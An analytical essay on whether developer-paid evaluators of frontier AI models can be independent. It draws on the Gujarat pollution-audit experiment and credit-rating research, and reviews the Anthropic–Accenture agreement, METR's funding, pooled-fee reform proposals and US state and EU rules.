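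A developer that pays for assurance gains from a favourable report whether or not the report is accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a favourable report would bring in $50 million of business from cautious customers. A strict evaluator approves the 40% of models that are sound and rejects the rest, while a lenient one approves 90%, including all the sound ones. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is sound can expect $25 million more business if it chooses the lenient evaluator. Its customers learn almost nothing from a lenient approval, which raises the chance that the model is sound only from 40% to 44%.

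One job can provide both advice and assurance. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's February analysis of automated research. The first covered the version METR originally received, and the second anticipated Anthropic's revisions. METR recommended the first to readers. If Anthropic made the revisions because of METR's criticism, METR's work served as advice, but readers could still see its verdict on the original analysis.

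The risk to independence is greater when an evaluator also sells advice or repairs to the developer it evaluates. An evaluator that helped design a safeguard would later be testing its own work, and it would have more income to lose by criticising the client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, so losing Enron as a client would have cost it more than twice the audit fee. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule barring AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. The drawback is that the people who know a system best from advising on it could no longer evaluate it.

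### The case against letting developers choose

Critics of the developer-pays model assume that developers choose their evaluators and prefer favourable reports, that evaluators want to be hired again, and that outsiders cannot check the results. If all of this is true, lenient evaluators get more work and outsiders cannot tell that they are lenient.

Developers currently choose their evaluators and control much else about the work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but gave it four. SecureBio tested less than it had planned. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

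Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist, but their scarcity gives them little power because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually run the tests itself and release the model anyway.

Developers may not always want favourable reports. A company trying to convince a sceptical government may gain more from a strict evaluator than from one that approves everything. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk analysis in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. Evaluators therefore do not always lose access when they criticise a developer, although Anthropic was under public pressure by then and other developers might have reacted differently.

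Evaluators can depend on a developer's goodwill even if they take no money from it. METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected how it designed its spring risk report. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". If this let companies withdraw without the public finding out, as the name suggests, readers cannot know whether any did. There are also few developers to work with, so an evaluator that offends a client can lose a large share of its income. The loss is 25% if it has four equally large clients, compared with 5% if it has twenty.

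Outsiders can rerun some published tests, but they usually can't judge how thoroughly a red team searched. They can trust every developer-paid report a little less in response. This protects them from some bad reports, but it also hurts strict evaluators, who work more carefully than lenient ones and get no more credit.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence on what happens when these conditions change. The state required many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

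Factories in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters reduced theirs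 most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The new fee was also well above what factories normally paid, so auditors could afford to do the work properly.

An AI regulator could copy the assignment of auditors and the central fund more easily than the repeated measurements. Suppose an auditor submits ten false readings and engineers check one reading in five at random. They have an 89% chance of checking at least one false reading, and their own measurement gives them a correct figure to compare it with. A second red team could rerun the first team's tests, but it could not establish how many flaws the first team should have found. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence that paid evaluators may mislead outsiders, but weaker evidence that the same reforms would fix AI evaluation.

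### What credit ratings add

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluators with these agencies because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) built a model of this market in *The Credit Ratings Game*. An agency privately learns whether an investment is good and then offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to use the rating. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. An agency that gives a bad investment a good rating earns the fee but may lose its reputation if the investment fails. In simplified form, it will inflate the rating when:

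*F* > *qR*

Here *F* is the income the evaluator would lose by being honest, *q* is the chance that someone exposes the inflated rating, and *R* is the value of the evaluator's reputation. If honesty would cost an evaluator $2 million and its reputation is worth $50 million, it has reason to be honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 4%. If it would also lose $3 million of other services it sells the client, *F* rises to $5 million and the threshold to 10%.

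In the model, agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. Competition can make the inflation worse, because an issuer with more agencies to choose from is more likely to find a good rating. This can happen even if every agency is honest. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators, each with a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in its AI model, and publishes only the best result. If the evaluators' errors are unrelated, the developer has a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report.

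Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating, and that agencies publish every rating they produce. With payment upfront, an agency no longer loses the current fee by giving a bad rating, although it may still lose future work. Publishing every rating would prevent the developer in the example from hiding its two unfavourable reports.

Older data suggest that who pays does affect ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average during those years. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers. Standard & Poor's raised its ratings mainly on bonds where it expected higher fees or had a stronger conflict of interest, so a general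 economic change is unlikely to explain the rise.

Evaluating AI models is probably more like rating mortgage securities than rating ordinary company bonds. Agencies that rated company bonds had thousands of issuers as clients, and investors could judge their ratings against decades of defaults. AI evaluators have a handful of large clients, and a new model may replace the one they tested before any flaw they missed becomes public.

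### Who funds evaluations now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside, or just over two per system card. The same outside organisations appear repeatedly across developers, and some developers fund an organisation that helps evaluate their models.

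The mapping cannot show whether any of these organisations reached a more favourable conclusion because of the funding. It also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other financial ties.

Funding is also concentrated among a small number of charities, companies and governments, which appear as funders significantly more often than they would by chance. An evaluator that refuses developers' money may therefore depend on a few charities. Charities have less reason than developers to want a model to pass, but if they share a view of which risks matter, evaluators may neglect other risks. In September, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

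### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to red-team models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The agreement lets Accenture work for other developers and Anthropic hire other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

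Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic defended this as a response to the urgency of the work, but said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". That preference is close to what critics of developer-paid evaluation want.

Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on the evaluation fee. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion in revenue that Accenture reported for its 2025 financial year. A small evaluator with Anthropic as its main client would depend on its fee much more.

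The companies' other business together is a bigger concern. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, they would make it harder for their colleagues to sell Claude projects. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

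Accenture also has reasons to be strict. Its clients rely on its judgement about technology, and some of them would suffer if it kept quiet about a dangerous model. It therefore has a lot of reputation to lose, but this discourages lenient evaluations only if outsiders have a fair chance of discovering them.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should require. They asked that embedded evaluators:

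- not be owned or governed by leading AI companies
- have no other significant commercial business with them
- accept no payment that depends on their findings

Accenture meets the condition on ownership, and there is no sign that its fee depends on its findings, but it does not appear to meet the condition on other business. The letter's minimum conditions don't prohibit a developer from paying its evaluator, so a firm with no other ties to Anthropic could have signed the same contract and met them. Gujarat's auditors could also have met them, which is a reason to doubt that the conditions are enough.

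The agreement makes good sense as a way for Anthropic to get advice. Anthropic gets experienced testers who know how large companies use AI, and its control over their work does little harm. Outsiders should give much less weight to a favourable report from Accenture than to one from an evaluator that sells nothing else to Anthropic. An unfavourable report would be more convincing, because it would go against Accenture's commercial interest.

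### METR's money and connections

Donations provide most of METR's funding. It lists The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.

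METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employee donations is stricter than its earlier policy. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding.

However, METR accepts free use of developers' models, including for research unrelated to a particular evaluation. With its current funding, it could probably pay for ordinary use if a company withdrew this benefit. Access to an unreleased model would be much harder to replace, because only the developer can provide it. METR has said that such access gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

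Critics also point to personal connections. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Several of its researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of its donors belong to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and has given a lot of attention to the risks of AI.

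These connections could bias METR in either direction. A researcher may hesitate to embarrass a friend at Anthropic, but a researcher whose donors worry about catastrophe may be too ready to find signs of it. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against simple favouritism, but weaker evidence against a shared outlook, because the two could disagree about one analysis and still overlook the same risks.

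Qualified evaluators without such connections would be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and advised the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met those they assess. METR's conflict-of-interest policy weighs a person's skills against possible bias. A larger field could adopt a stricter rule that excludes anyone with a close tie.

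### Other ways to choose and pay

The cheapest alternative is to keep the developer-pays model and rely on evaluators' reputations. Evaluators can disclose their time, access and conflicts of interest, as AEF-1 calls for. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that its test of Astra was shorter than planned. Developers could also pay in advance and let evaluators publish every report, as Bolton and colleagues proposed for ratings. But a developer could still choose an evaluator known to be lenient, and reputation does little to discipline evaluators if nobody discovers the flaws they missed.

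Pooled fees remove the direct payment from developer to evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that developers would pay into on a sliding scale. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the results. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block.

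The largest developers could easily afford this. If ten developers each paid $10 million a year (an invented figure), the fund would have $100 million. Anthropic's contribution would be about 0.015% of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Pooled funding can still give the industry influence. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products. Every five years, the regulator and the industry renegotiate the programme, including its targets for review times. A voluntary pool protects independence even less, because contributors can leave. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

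Kalkar and colleagues also cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors and collects compulsory fees from the companies they audit. The board is a good precedent for collecting the money, but less so for separating evaluators from the companies they examine, because the fees fund the board and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate body assign evaluators, so that developers do not choose their own. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan. A committee would first check their expertise and security, then compare prices. The developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

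Assignment works best when there are many suitable evaluators. If only three can test a model for biological risks and two have conflicts of interest, the committee has only one option. Regular rotation would also waste knowledge, since each new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Assignment may also meet political resistance. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured securities, but the final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the Commission never introduced an assignment system.

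Public funding removes the evaluator's financial dependence on developers. It also suits tests that need classified information or have no commercial buyer. But the evaluator then depends on politicians, who may cut its budget or want their country's AI companies to succeed. One compromise is the model used by the Health Effects Institute, a US air-pollution research organization that receives money from both the government and vehicle makers and uses separate committees to oversee and review its research.

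For assurance, I expect compulsory pooled fees and outside assignment to work best together. With pooled fees alone, the developer still chooses the evaluator, and with outside assignment alone, the evaluator still depends on the developer for payment.

Neither reform would stop a developer from limiting what evaluators learn. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. Even an evaluator with independent funding would need those employees' help.

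### What the law requires

In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Some American states have gone further, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the American measures.

| Measure | Status | What it requires or creates | What it leaves open |
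|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large developers' handling of catastrophic risks, from 2028 | Names no body to approve auditors |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state scheme for recognising qualified evaluators | Developers need not use one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved evaluators | Companies decide whether to take part |
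| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Signatories use outside evaluators for serious risks, with exceptions | Companies can decline to sign |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Assessments every six months by federally licensed evaluators | Not yet law |

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the leading AI companies. A strict reading would exclude any auditor that a developer pays. A looser reading would let a developer pay for the audit as long as the auditor had no other significant income from that developer, which is roughly how financial auditing works. The choice between these readings may matter more than the requirement for an audit, because Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and Illinois could end up with a similar system if developers choose and pay their auditors.

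California regulates evaluators but does not require companies to hire them. Organisations can apply for recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Recognition could still become valuable if insurers or large customers begin to ask for it. Connecticut gives companies a more direct reason to take part, because those that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This also gives them another reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

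The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outside evaluator. The Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. A company that signs it agrees to use qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show its compliance in other ways.

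Compulsory audits need not require a huge workforce. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If ten developers each needed an audit of that size every year, six full-time people could do the work. Audits ten times as thorough would need about 60. Hiring even that many may be difficult at first. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. New firms would probably enter the market, and a developer that wanted only a certificate could choose the cheapest.

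Making audits compulsory also changes who benefits from a shortage of auditors. Once Illinois' audits become compulsory, a developer can no longer skip the audit if an evaluator demands more time, so a scarce and respected auditor can insist on better terms. The European code, by contrast, lets a developer go ahead without an evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one.
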